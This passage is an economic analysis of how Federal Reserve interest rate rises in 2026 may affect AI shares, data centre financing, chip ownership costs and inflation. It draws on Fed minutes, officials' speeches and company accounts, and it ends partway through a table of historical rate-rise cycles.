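A simple way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether government bond yields rose or fell as shares fell. If a higher discount rate is driving shares down, yields should rise. If investors fear for profits, yields tend to fall, because investors buy government bonds for safety and expect a weaker economy to bring lower interest rates.

Technology shares sold off on three days in early June.

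| Day | Technology shares | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Broadcom −12.6%, other chip shares lower | −4 basis points | −1 basis point |
| 5 June | SOX −10.3% | +11 basis points | +6 basis points |
| 9 June | Heavy selling, while most other sectors held up | −4 basis points | −2 basis points |

Only the 5 June fall looks like a sell-off over interest rates. On the morning of 4 June, *Bond Market Update* described investors buying Treasuries for safety as technology shares fell. On 9 June, it described bonds as "largely undisturbed" by the selling of technology shares.

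The small declines in yields on 4 June and 9 June may be weak evidence of what shareholders feared, because oil prices also fell. US crude dropped about 3% on both days on hopes of peace with Iran, and cheaper oil lowers yields by reducing expected inflation. Still, those days show that technology shares could fall hard when yields were not rising. On 5 June, yields rose despite cheaper oil.

The check should also consider how much yields rose. On 5 June they rose, as a rates explanation requires, but by far too little to account for the fall in shares. A better check compares the fall in shares with their duration multiplied by the rise in the ten-year yield. If AI shares with a duration of 25 lose 5% on a day when the yield rises 20 basis points, rates could explain the whole fall. If the yield rises only 5 basis points, rates explain about a quarter of the same fall.

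Intraday yields are also useful, because falling shares can pull yields down. The thirty-year yield's partial retreat on 5 June might mean that the first shock had worn off, or that frightened shareholders were buying bonds. If they were buying bonds, the closing yield understates how much rates contributed to the fall. And if the Fed leads investors to expect a recession, long-term yields may drop along with shares, making a sell-off caused by the Fed look like one caused by worries about profits.

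## Can higher rates slow AI spending itself?

Higher interest rates can slow AI spending, but a rise of one percentage point probably has little effect on the largest companies, which pay for much of their construction out of profits. Companies that depend on lenders have more reason to cut back. A drop in spending would reduce chipmakers' profits, which is a separate danger to shareholders from a higher discount rate.

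### Where the money comes from

In July 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that spending on data centres could reach about $3 trillion by 2028, and that the hyperscalers could cover half of it from their own cash flow. It expected a further $200 billion to come from corporate debt, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* The remaining $1.3 trillion or so would have to come from other sources, such as private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market).

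Companies have since sold far more bonds than that. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle alone had issued more than $300 billion since the start of 2025. (Many analysts count Oracle, which sells software and rents out computing power, as a fifth hyperscaler.) Some of the money may have replaced old debt or paid for other things. But *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted this shift to borrowing in January. The paper, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, said AI investment would outgrow the companies' operating cash flow, so they would have to borrow, increasingly from private credit.

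The published counts of these bonds are hard to reconcile. *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' 2025 sales at $121 billion. Subtracting that from $300 billion leaves about $180 billion for roughly the first half of 2026, but the forecast in Fortune for the top five hyperscalers was $175 billion for the whole year. The counts probably cover different bonds, but they all show borrowing growing quickly. The forecast in Fortune rises to $300 billion a year after that.

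Hyperscalers also borrow in ways that barely show in their accounts. For Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl used a separate company, which raised $27 billion in loans from private credit funds and $3 billion from Blue Owl. In such deals, the separate company owes the debt and the hyperscaler rents the building. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligation to pay rent is much like a debt.

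At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future data centre rent, according to figures from the credit rating agency Moody's cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). About $662 billion of this was for leases that had not begun, which accounting rules keep off the balance sheet. These leases alone exceeded all the debt Moody's attributed to the five companies.

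Smaller data centre companies have no large profits to draw on. The best-known, CoreWeave, buys Nvidia chips and rents them to AI companies. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

Companies can also sell new shares. SpaceX raised $86 billion in its June listing and sold $25 billion of bonds a few days later. Nvidia, which earns more from the boom than almost any other company, also sold $25 billion of bonds that month, its first bond sale in five years.

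### Fixed rates, floating rates and refinancing

A rise in interest rates affects a borrower only when the rate on its debt changes, and corporate bonds usually pay a fixed rate until they mature. In February 2026, Alphabet borrowed £1 billion for 100 years, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Fed's decisions will not change the interest Alphabet pays on that bond during its term.

Bank loans and many private credit loans have floating rates, which follow short-term rates within a few months. Large loans for a single data centre can have fixed or floating rates. It is hard to say how much AI debt has a floating rate, because so much of it is held in private funds and separate companies. Gomes (2026) treats this lack of information as the main worry in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*.

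| Source of money | Amount | How higher rates raise the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own cash flow | About half of $3 trillion by 2028 | The cash could earn more elsewhere |
| Corporate bonds | Over $300 billion from four companies since the start of 2025 | New bonds cost more, old ones don't |
| Private credit | $27 billion for Hyperion alone | At once if the rate floats, otherwise at refinancing |
| Leases | $969 billion promised by five companies | Landlords pay more to borrow and may charge higher rents |
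| Debt of smaller companies | $46.9 billion at CoreWeave | On floating loans and on all new debt |
| New shares | $86 billion at SpaceX | Lower share prices raise less money |

The separate companies that own data centres may have the hardest time refinancing. Shaping Tomorrow reports that hyperscalers prefer short leases because AI hardware lasts only four to six years. The building lasts much longer, so its owner could need a new tenant and a new loan at about the same time. Both would be hard to find if AI had gone out of favour. To reassure lenders, hyperscalers sometimes guarantee part of the building's value at the end of the lease, as Meta did for $28 billion. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* adds that banks provide credit lines to the companies that own the data centres, so refinancing trouble could spread to the banks.

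When companies sell new shares to pay for construction, the amount they raise depends on their share price. A company that sells a fixed number of shares after their price falls 10% raises 10% less. If higher rates push down AI shares, companies that rely on selling new shares have less to spend on chips, even if they have no debt.

### The yearly cost of a chip and a building

Owning a chip costs money in two ways. The owner pays interest on the purchase price, or gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere, and the chip loses value as it wears out or better ones come along. As a share of the purchase price,

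yearly cost = r + d

where r is the interest rate and d is the share of its value that the asset loses each year.

With interest at 5%, chips that lose 20% of their value a year cost their owner 25% of their price annually. A company that buys $1 billion of them has to earn $250 million a year, after electricity and other running costs, to break even. If interest rises to 6%, the annual cost rises to 26%, or $260 million, which is 4% more. For a building that loses 3% of its value a year, the same rise in interest increases the annual cost from 8% of its price to 9%, which is 12.5% more.

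A one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate therefore raises the cost by about 1/(r + d) per cent. This is the duration formula for shares, 1/(r − g), with g = −d because the asset loses a fraction d of its value each year. The duration is 4 years for the chip and 12.5 years for the building.

The table adds two cases. One is a chip that becomes obsolete in about three years, the upper end of Storm's estimate. The other is a data centre whose budget is 60% chips and 40% buildings and power supply.

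| Asset | Loss of value per year | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 6% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with a three-year life | 33% | 38% | 39% | 2.6% |
| Chip with a five-year life | 20% | 25% | 26% | 4% |
| Data centre, 60% chips | 13.2% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 5.5% |
| Building or power plant | 3% | 8% | 9% | 12.5% |

A quarter-point rise adds only 1% to the yearly cost of the five-year chip and about 3% to the building's. Krugman's point that digital equipment is short-lived is more persuasive for AI spending than for share prices.

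How fast chips lose value matters much more than the Fed. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). If owners conclude that chips lose 15% of their value a year instead of 20%, the yearly cost of owning them drops from 25% to 20%, as much as if interest rates had fallen from 5% to zero. If a better generation of chips makes existing ones lose 25% a year, the cost rises as much as if interest rates had doubled.

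CoreWeave's accounts suggest that the example is realistic. *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (CoreWeave, 2026) reports an adjusted profit of $1,510 million before interest, tax and depreciation for the second quarter of 2026, and adjusted operating income of $128 million. The difference, about $1.4 billion, is mostly depreciation of its chips. Net interest was $640 million, or about a third of the combined cost of depreciation and interest, against a fifth in the example, because CoreWeave borrows at more than 5%. If its average rate is around 7%, one more percentage point on all of its debt would raise the combined cost by between 4% and 5%.

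The formula gives the change in cost, but how much less a company builds depends on what it expects to earn. The formula also treats chips and buildings separately, although chips are useless without a building and electricity. If a developer delays a power plant because its cost has risen 12.5%, chips worth several times as much may have to wait. A hyperscaler could avoid this by covering the extra cost itself, since buildings and power account for only 3.2 of the 18.2 points of yearly cost in the mixed data centre above.

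### Hoffman's argument that AI companies ignore the Fed

In October 2025, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said that small changes in interest rates would not sway the companies building data centres. He argued that actual earnings supported the spending, unlike in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s (Ma, 2025). The Fed was cutting rates at the time, so his claim had barely been tested.

A year later, rates were rising, and Hoffman (2026) argued in the Semafor article *The AI boom doesn't answer to the Fed* that the AI giants kept borrowing anyway. Hoffman thinks this weakens the Fed's main tool against inflation. If one of the economy's largest groups of spenders keeps spending as before when rates rise, everyone else has to cut back more to bring inflation down by the same amount.

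The arithmetic supports Hoffman's view. If the top hyperscalers sell $300 billion of bonds a year at interest rates one percentage point higher, their yearly interest bill rises by $3 billion after one year and $9 billion after three. Goldman forecasts $5.3 trillion of spending for 2025–2030, or about $880 billion a year on average, so that $9 billion would be about 1% of annual spending. Managers also tend not to change the returns they require when rates change, as McKinsey found in the years of near-zero rates.

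The Federal Reserve's June minutes describe the same imbalance, with credit easy to get for large businesses and somewhat tight for many households and small firms. Officials saw no sign of AI investment slowing, and companies kept announcing larger spending plans than expected.

However, the companies' continued borrowing doesn't prove that rates have no effect. They might have borrowed even more at lower rates. They may also be borrowing more because their spending has outgrown their cash, or because they expect rates to rise further and want to lock in today's rate. A simple correlation between rates and borrowing is a poor guide to the effect of rates, as it was for yields and share prices.

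At a press conference on 28 October, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh rejected a common view that the expected returns on AI are too high for borrowing costs to matter. "Interest rates get in the cracks", he said, as quoted in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026). The Fed had left its rate at 3.75% to 4% before he spoke, a quarter point higher than in June.

Warsh is right that a high average return doesn't settle the question. Suppose a company expects its three projects to return 30%, 15% and 7.5%. If the cost of money rises from 7% to 8%, the company should drop the 7.5% project and still build the other two. The effect of higher rates therefore depends on how many projects are expected to return barely more than the cost of money, and nobody outside the companies knows that number. The hyperscalers probably had few such projects in 2026, because AI computing was in short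 supply.

If Hoffman is right, the news is mixed for AI shareholders. Chipmakers keep their orders, which protects their profits over the next few years. But the Fed may then have to raise rates further to control inflation, which would lower the present value of later profits.

### CoreWeave and Oracle

A rise in interest rates that adds only 4% to the cost of chips can take a much larger share of profit from a company with thin margins. For example, two companies might each borrow $1 billion to buy chips at a yearly cost of $250 million. After running costs, one earns $400 million a year from the chips, for a profit of $150 million, and the other earns $270 million, for a profit of $20 million. A one-point rise in rates adds $10 million to each company's yearly cost, which is 7% of the first company's profit and half of the second's.

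CoreWeave is in a worse position than either. In the third quarter of 2026, it had operating income of $207 million and interest costs of $846 million, so its operations earned about a quarter of the interest it owed. It lost $709 million that quarter. One more percentage point of interest on all its debt would cost about $470 million a year, though the increase would be smaller at first because some of the debt has a fixed rate.

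CoreWeave's interest bill grew mainly because the company borrowed more to buy more chips, not because of the Fed. Its interest costs rose 173% in a year and its revenue rose 168%, so interest took about 23% of revenue in both years.

Dina does report one clear reaction to the cost of borrowing. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said the company did not intend to sell any more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 at current yields. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails to pay. CoreWeave was instead planning a loan backed by customer contracts, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. This was about half the yield on its junk bonds (bonds with a high risk of default), which must therefore have been around 14% or 15%.

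At those rates, a chip that loses 20% of its value a year costs about 27% of its price annually with the secured loan and 34% or 35% with new junk bonds. The gap between the two borrowing rates equals nearly 30 quarter-point Fed increases. Lenders' trust in CoreWeave and its customers matters far more to the company than the policy rate does.

CoreWeave changed how it borrows but did not spend less. It expected capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times its revenue. During the third quarter it raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. It also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. Some of the money for CoreWeave's chips therefore comes from companies with better access to cash, so CoreWeave depends less on lenders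 as long as those customers want more computing.

Contracts worth $132.5 billion in future revenue help CoreWeave borrow, but they also commit it to buying chips it has not yet paid for. If it agreed the contract prices in advance and borrowing costs rise before the chips arrive, its profit on the contracts shrinks.

Oracle is less fragile than CoreWeave because it has an established and profitable software business, but its profits are much smaller than those of the other four hyperscalers. Like them, it has sold bonds on a large scale, and higher rates will not change the interest on the fixed-rate bonds it has already sold. It is more exposed through future borrowing and through long leases, which it must pay even if its AI customers order less than they promised.

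If only the weaker companies cut back, the direct effect on the boom would be small. CoreWeave's capital spending in 2026 equals about 4% of the yearly average Goldman forecasts for the four hyperscalers. A default could do more damage by scaring lenders away from other data centres. The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be* reports that John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was not especially worried about this because highly profitable companies do much of the spending.

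### Signs of strain in 2026

Private credit was already slowing in June. According to the Fed's minutes, much less new money was going into business development companies, funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, and more of their investors were asking for their money back. A fund that has to repay its investors has less to lend. The slowdown came at a bad time for the AI boom, which Aldasoro and colleagues had expected to rely increasingly on private credit.

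The private credit market may also be too small for what AI companies need. Shaping Tomorrow cites an estimate that private credit worldwide totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. The $1.3 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected to come from sources other than the hyperscalers' cash and corporate debt equals most of that total, although private credit would supply only part of the $1.3 trillion.

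The minutes do not attribute the slowdown to interest rates, and other kinds of lending were doing well. Banks were lending more, bond sales remained solid, partly because of AI, and sales of loans to heavily indebted companies had picked up. If the Fed had been restricting credit in general, those markets should have weakened too. Investors in private credit may have been more worried about the borrowers than about rates, since the funds lend a lot to technology companies and investors had feared earlier in the year that AI would ruin many software businesses.

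In August, Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to help its customers fund AI infrastructure. But a supplier that helps customers finance their purchases may be worried that they can't raise enough money on their own, and it has more to lose if they later fail to pay.

By the autumn, lenders were becoming choosier. On 15 October, Hoffman argued in Semafor's *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) that financing would be the next constraint on the boom, and five days later that the AI giants kept borrowing regardless of the Fed. Both claims can be true if lenders compete to finance Alphabet and avoid companies like CoreWeave. Warsh mentioned that credit spreads, the extra yield that risky borrowers pay over government debt, were widening for some assets, which also suggests that lenders were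 becoming more selective. Worries about financing then contributed to the fall in AI shares in November.

Lenders have good reason to be more cautious than shareholders. If an AI company does far better than expected, its shareholders may make ten times their money, but its lenders get only the agreed interest. If it fails, both can lose nearly everything. *Financing the AI boom* noted in January that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt markets, and that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. A company that disappoints could therefore lose access to credit even while the Fed is holding or cutting rates.

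## Is the AI boom itself pushing interest rates up?

The AI boom helped push US interest rates up in 2026, though its effect was probably moderate and added to pressure from tariffs and expensive oil. AI companies' spending raises some prices and absorbs savings, which gives the Fed reasons to raise rates, and higher rates can then hurt AI shares. The Fed's threat to the boom, usually treated as external, therefore comes partly from the boom itself. In a November article for the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., Duprey described this cycle and found it ironic that the industry's success could lead to policies that hurt it.

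The Federal Reserve's minutes for June 2026 mention AI more than 20 times, compared with once a year earlier, by Horwich's count. The Fed's staff raised their inflation forecast partly because of the AI buildout's effect on consumer prices. They attributed the faster rise in goods prices largely to tariffs and AI. Many of the officials who set rates expected strong demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity. Some noted that high share prices, driven partly by optimism about AI, were supporting demand.

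Most officials also thought inflation could last longer if the economy grew faster than its capacity to produce, and they named AI investment as one reason it might grow that fast. The staff expected output to grow about as fast as capacity in 2026 and only slightly faster over the following two years.

### Scarce chips and expensive electricity

Data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips, steel and electricity, and suppliers can't expand quickly. In June, Apple raised prices across its computers and tablets, including a 25% increase for the iPad Air. Nintendo announced a higher price for its Switch 2 console, and both companies cited the cost of memory and storage. Horwich reports that steelmakers blame data centres for their higher electricity bills, while data centre construction pushes up the price of steel.

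Technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of what consumers buy. Even if all consumer technology became 10% more expensive in a year, that would add only 0.7 percentage points to inflation. In May, inflation was about two points above the Fed's target. Electricity bills and higher costs for other businesses add to the effect, but the minutes include no estimate of the total.

A price that jumps once and then stays level adds to annual inflation for only twelve months, so central banks tend not to react to a tariff or an oil shock that they expect to pass. Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the Minneapolis Fed, said AI's effect on inflation could last longer, because data centre investment may reach trillions of dollars and continue for years.

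Raising interest rates reduces inflation more effectively when the cause is strong demand rather than an oil shortage, but the largest AI companies respond little to borrowing costs. Higher rates may therefore free up steel and electricians mostly by slowing house building, which would not increase the supply of memory chips.

### Spending out of stock market gains

The S&P 500 rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth, and that the gains since 2022 add roughly 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumer spending each year. AI accounts for only part of this extra spending, since share prices would probably have risen somewhat without it.

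The richest 10% of households own almost 90% of the shares and mutual funds that Americans hold, so the extra spending comes mainly from them. Fed officials noted in June that lower-income households were relying more on credit to keep up their spending. Strong total spending can therefore give the Fed a reason to raise rates while many households are struggling.

When shares fall, this spending should shrink. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would undo 45% of its gain since 2022. On McKay's estimate, that would lower consumer spending by roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP, which would give the Fed less reason to raise rates.

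### Competition for savings

Building data centres also uses savings that could have been lent to other borrowers. Economists analyse this using the neutral rate, the policy rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. If companies want to invest more and people don't save more, the interest rate that balances saving and investment rises, and so does the neutral rate.

The Fed's policy rate was about 3.6% in June 2026. If the neutral rate is 3.25%, that policy rate slows the economy slightly. If AI investment raises the neutral rate to 4%, the same policy rate stimulates the economy, and the Fed would have to raise it to about 4.35% to slow the economy as much as before.

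Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was about $200 billion in 2024 and is forecast to reach nearly $1 trillion by 2027. All private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year, so spending by these five companies could equal almost a fifth of it. Even the part they pay for out of profits can add to the pressure on interest rates, because Microsoft can't keep cash it spends on a data centre in Treasury bills or return it to shareholders, who might have bought bonds with it.

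John Williams of the New York Fed said in November 2025 that large AI investments in the US were affecting global demand for capital, according to investingLive's *More from NY Fed Pres. Williams*. EconoTimes' *Dudley Sees AI Funding Needs Outlasting Their Growth Boost* (2026) reports that the minutes of the Fed's September 2026 meeting summarised market commentary linking heavy AI borrowing to higher Treasury yields. Roytburg's article on hyperscaler debt reports that Warsh also named the hyperscalers as one reason for higher borrowing costs.

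Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk while AI spending has grown. AI spending could still have raised rates. If people save about the same amount whatever the interest rate, extra demand for funds raises the rate and house builders cut back, leaving total investment almost unchanged. But housing would also have shrunk if rates had been high only because of tariffs and oil, so the investment figures can't show how much AI has raised the neutral rate.

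Cristina Arellano, another Minneapolis Fed economist, thinks AI raises the neutral rate in the short and medium run, but she gives a reason to expect a modest effect. In economists' models, the neutral rate depends mainly on how fast consumption grows, and technology's share of consumption is less than half its share of output.

### Warsh's argument that AI lowers inflation

Before becoming chair, Kevin Warsh emphasised the opposite effect. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force", meaning it would slow the rise in prices. He based much of his case for cutting interest rates on this prediction, according to MarketWatch's partly critical article *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (May 2026).

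If workers produce more per hour, their employer can pay them more without charging customers more. With pay rising 3.4% a year, as in May 2026, and productivity growing 2%, the labour cost of each product would rise by about 1.4%. If AI lifted productivity growth to 3%, that cost would rise by only about 0.4%. Warsh's earlier position was that the economy could then grow faster without higher inflation, which might allow the Fed to lower rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

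Horwich cites some support from European researchers, who found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. That is a correlation across sectors, and firms in sectors where prices were already rising slowly may have adopted AI sooner. Lower inflation in a few sectors also might not lower the national rate if customers spend what they save on something else.

Programmers use AI heavily, so software should be one of the first places to look for falling prices. Software used to get cheaper, but its consumer and producer price indexes have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared. The consumer index is a poor test because it counted flash drives and other blank storage media as software. Fed economists estimated that storage media may have caused about a quarter of the rise in the software part of the PCE index between November 2025 and March 2026. Part of the apparent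 evidence against Warsh therefore reflects the memory chip shortage.

The more serious objection is that Warsh could be right about productivity and still be wrong about interest rates. If AI makes investment more profitable and people expect higher incomes, companies will want to borrow more and households will want to save less, both of which raise the neutral rate. The Fed might then need a higher policy rate than before to keep inflation at 2%, even while AI lowers companies' costs.

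### Demand first, productivity later

A data centre adds to demand as soon as construction starts, but it raises productivity elsewhere only after it is running and its customers have learned to use its services. Some officials at the Fed's June meeting expected the productivity gains from AI to lag behind its boost to demand.

Studies of earlier general-purpose technologies have found that measured productivity follows a J-shaped path. It falls at first, because companies spend time and money on retraining and new equipment, and then climbs. McKay points out that electricity and computers took decades to change how businesses worked. He also doubts that the first gains from AI will ease the shortages, since faster coding doesn't make it much easier to build a data centre.

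Productivity figures up to early 2026 gave Warsh little support. In the information sector, about 6% of the economy, output per worker jumped in 2023, then fell for four quarters. It rose again through 2025, but within its normal range. Three measures for the whole economy showed no new boom, and the one that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines had been declining since 2024. The Fed's statement of 17 June nevertheless called productivity growth strong. Growth may have been good by recent standards but slower than in the mid-2000s, and it could have had little to do with AI.

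Williams's (2026) speech in Iceland in May, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, discussed how an economy responds when productivity starts growing faster. People can't easily recognise such a change while it is happening, so their expectations adjust slowly. At first the economy behaves as if the faster growth were temporary, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

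This delay could help Warsh's case for a while. If output rises before people expect to be richer, supply may grow faster than demand, and inflation may fall. Goolsbee's scenario is the reverse, in which people expect a boom and spend the gains before the extra output exists.

American households in 2026 seem to fit neither description neatly. McKay doubts that many of them connect an AI-rich future with their own incomes. But demand rose anyway, because investors had already bid up AI shares and companies were already building. McKay thinks AI had so far increased demand by more than it had increased what the economy could produce.

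### How Fed officials and Dudley judged it

In early July, Williams said AI-driven demand was the cause of inflation he was watching most closely and could force the Fed to raise rates if it persisted (Capurro, 2026, *Fed’s Williams says AI is now his main inflation concern*). In a speech on 15 July, republished by the Bank for International Settlements, he listed it as the third driver of inflation, after tariffs and the disruption from the war. He described a race between supply and surging demand but thought interest rates were in the right place, as 信報's *聯儲局丨威廉斯指目前利率處於合適位置* reported. He expected inflation of about 3.25% at the end of the year and economic growth of 2% to 2.25%.

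By 23 November, he had raised those forecasts to about 3.5% and 2.75%, and he said the Fed still had work to do, although it had raised its rate in September. In the speech, which the economist Claudia Sahm quotes at length, Williams expected inflation to slow to just above 2% in 2027 as the effects of tariffs faded, energy prices returned to normal and the supply of AI-related goods caught up with demand. He saw "little evidence" that these price rises were spilling over into broader inflation, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams says inflation still too high, signals more rate hikes possible* (2026).

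Sahm (2026), in *Work to Do*, points out that Williams did not list rate rises among the things that will bring inflation down. He also expected growth to stay strong and unemployment to fall, which would be odd if the Fed were slowing the economy much. Sahm concludes that the rate rises are insurance in case something goes wrong. Her reading is plausible, but Fed officials usually base their forecasts on the policy they think is right, so Williams may have assumed some rate rises without listing them.

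Other officials put more weight on AI. Goolsbee said that data centre construction and AI investment were contributing to "disturbingly high" inflation (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026). He later warned that demand might outrun the economy's capacity (EconoTimes, *Goolsbee Links AI Investment to Risk of U.S. Economy Overheating*, 2026). Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, also thought AI investment was adding to inflation and considered the timing and size of the productivity gains uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

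As chair, Warsh did not use his hopes for productivity to push through rate cuts. In August he said recent data did not show a meaningful improvement in underlying inflation and suggested that rates might have to rise (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed*). On 16 November he told a conference on AI and productivity that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average. He did not mention inflation, but warned that expected returns on AI might fall and bring down share prices and the economy.

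Bill Dudley, who ran the New York Fed before Williams, expected AI investment to add less to growth in 2027 while its need for funding kept pressure on interest rates. He made the argument in a Bloomberg Opinion column of 21 October, which EconoTimes summarises. Investment can add less to growth even as it needs more funding, because growth depends partly on the increase in investment and funding depends on the total. For example, if AI investment went from $400 billion to $700 billion and then to $900 billion, the increase would shrink from $300 billion to $200 billion, but the total to be funded would still rise.

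Dudley thought higher rates could hold back housing, purchases of durable goods and investment outside AI. He also thought shares might give back some of their gains once AI spending peaked and declined. If that weakened the economy, the Fed could cut rates by more than futures prices implied. A slump in AI would therefore remove some of the pressure that had raised rates. That would help shareholders less if tariffs or oil kept inflation high and stopped the Fed from cutting.

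### When higher rates need not hurt AI shares

In the constant-growth formula, a higher discount rate lowers a share's price only if expected growth rises by less than the discount rate does. Investors who raise their forecasts for the economy because AI is working should raise their forecasts for successful AI companies even more. But if the Fed raises rates to suppress inflation, it slows spending, which gives investors no reason to expect higher profits.

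The examples in the table start with a discount rate of 8% and dividend growth of 3%, then raise the discount rate permanently to 8.5%. When AI speeds up the economy, long-run economic growth rises by a quarter point, half the increase in the discount rate, because Gormsen and Lazarus associate each extra point of growth with interest rates about two points higher. The AI company's growth is assumed to rise by three quarters of a point.

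| Why rates rise | Company | New growth rate | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the economy | AI company | 3.75% | +5% |
| AI speeds up the economy | Company that grows with the economy | 3.25% | −5% |
| The Fed suppresses inflation | AI company that keeps its orders | 3% | −9% |
| The Fed suppresses inflation | AI company that loses orders | 2.75% | −13% |

If AI raises interest rates by speeding up growth, the losses from higher rates may fall mostly on companies outside AI. The S&P 500 and profit forecasts both rose between the Fed's April and June meetings, which partly fits this case. Treasury yields also rose over those weeks because strong economic data pushed up inflation-adjusted rates, even as investors' near-term inflation expectations fell.

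The last two rows overstate the danger from a normal rate increase to fight inflation, because the Fed would probably reverse it within a few years, and a temporary rise barely lowers the value of distant profits. So the Fed is more likely to hurt AI shares by reducing profits or making investors nervous than through the discount rate alone. A higher neutral rate could last much longer than an increase meant to fight inflation.

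Dudley's forecast for 2027 would be awkward for AI shareholders, because rates would stay high while the boom added less to growth. Williams's forecast looks better for them, but it is not clearly good for chipmakers. If the supply of chips catches up with demand, inflation should ease, but so should the high prices that chipmakers charge during a shortage. A permanent quarter-point fall in the discount rate would raise the price of a share with a duration of 25 by about 6%. If a chipmaker also lost 6% of its profit in every future year, that would roughly cancel the gain.

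## Have Fed rate rises ended expansions and technology booms before?

The Fed raised interest rates before every US recession between 1965 and 2020, but the rises probably caused only about half of those recessions. Technology shares have moved even less consistently when the Fed raised rates. The Nasdaq Composite gained 88% in the eight months after the Fed began raising rates in 1999, fell by a third in 2022, and gained 43% in 2023 while the policy rate climbed past 5%.

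### What Dornbusch said

In the late 1990s, Rudi Dornbusch remarked that no postwar expansion died of old age because the Fed murdered them all. The wording varies, but this is the version people usually repeat. Dornbusch was a German-born professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who trained a generation of economists and policymakers, according to The Globalist's *Rudi Dornbusch* (2002).

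An expansion is the period between two recessions. In April 1998, the US expansion had just reached seven years, as a lecture published by the St. Louis Fed (1998) noted. In the Wall Street Journal that July, Dornbusch predicted that it would run forever, because the country did not need a recession and had the tools to avoid one. The saying also gave grounds for optimism: if only the Fed ends expansions, and inflation is too low to give it a reason to raise rates, the expansion should continue. It ended in early 2001, less than a year after a round of rate rises, so the forecast was wrong, and the saying could explain why.

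The saying is about recessions. McGeever extends it to the stock market, but that needs separate evidence because shares can crash without a recession, as they did in 1987 and 2022.

### Do expansions die of old age?

The first half of the saying holds up well. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, tested it with survival analysis, the statistics that insurers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. He fitted a standard curve, the Weibull distribution, to the lengths of past expansions. In that curve, the chance that an expansion of age t ends in the next month is roughly

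(k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1)

where λ sets the typical length and k determines the effect of age. If k is 1, age makes no difference. If k is 2, an expansion that has lasted 80 months is twice as likely to end next month as one that has lasted 40.

For expansions since the Second World War, the estimated risk of ending barely rose with age. A 50-month-old expansion had about a 2% chance of ending in the next month and a 23% chance of ending within a year, and the risk for an 80-month-old one was hardly any higher. Between 1854 and 1938, older expansions were more likely to end than younger ones. Rudebusch attributes the change mainly to governments actively trying to prevent recessions, and partly to the growth of services, which depend less on stocks of unsold goods.

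The US expansion was about 74 months old in June 2026, and Rudebusch's result suggests that its age was no reason to expect a recession. But a recession risk that stays constant as expansions age does not show that the Fed ends them, because random oil shocks and banking crises would produce the same pattern. There have been only about a dozen postwar expansions, so the test could easily miss a modest effect of age. Rudebusch also studied the economy rather than the stock market, so his result does not support McGeever's companion claim that stock market rallies rarely end because of their age.

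### How many recessions did the Fed cause?

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, reviewed the eleven times between 1965 and 2019 when the Fed raised rates substantially. The table uses figures from his lecture slides, *Landings, Soft and Hard* (2022). He measured the rate that banks actually paid, so his dates differ a little from those of the Fed's announcements.

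| Rates rose | Percentage points | Next recession began | Fall in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1965 – Nov 1966 | 1.75 | No recession | – |
| July 1967 – Aug 1969 | 5.40 | January 1970 | 0.6% |
| Feb 1972 – July 1974 | 9.60 | December 1973 | 2.7% |
| Jan 1977 – Apr 1980 | 13.00 | February 1980 | 2.2% |
| July 1980 – Jan 1981 | 10.00 | August 1981 | 2.1% |
| Feb 1983 – Aug 1984 | 3.15 | No recession | – |
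| Mar 1988 – Apr 1989 | 3.25 | August 1990 | 1.4% |
| Dec 1993 – Apr 1995 | 3.10 | No recession | – |
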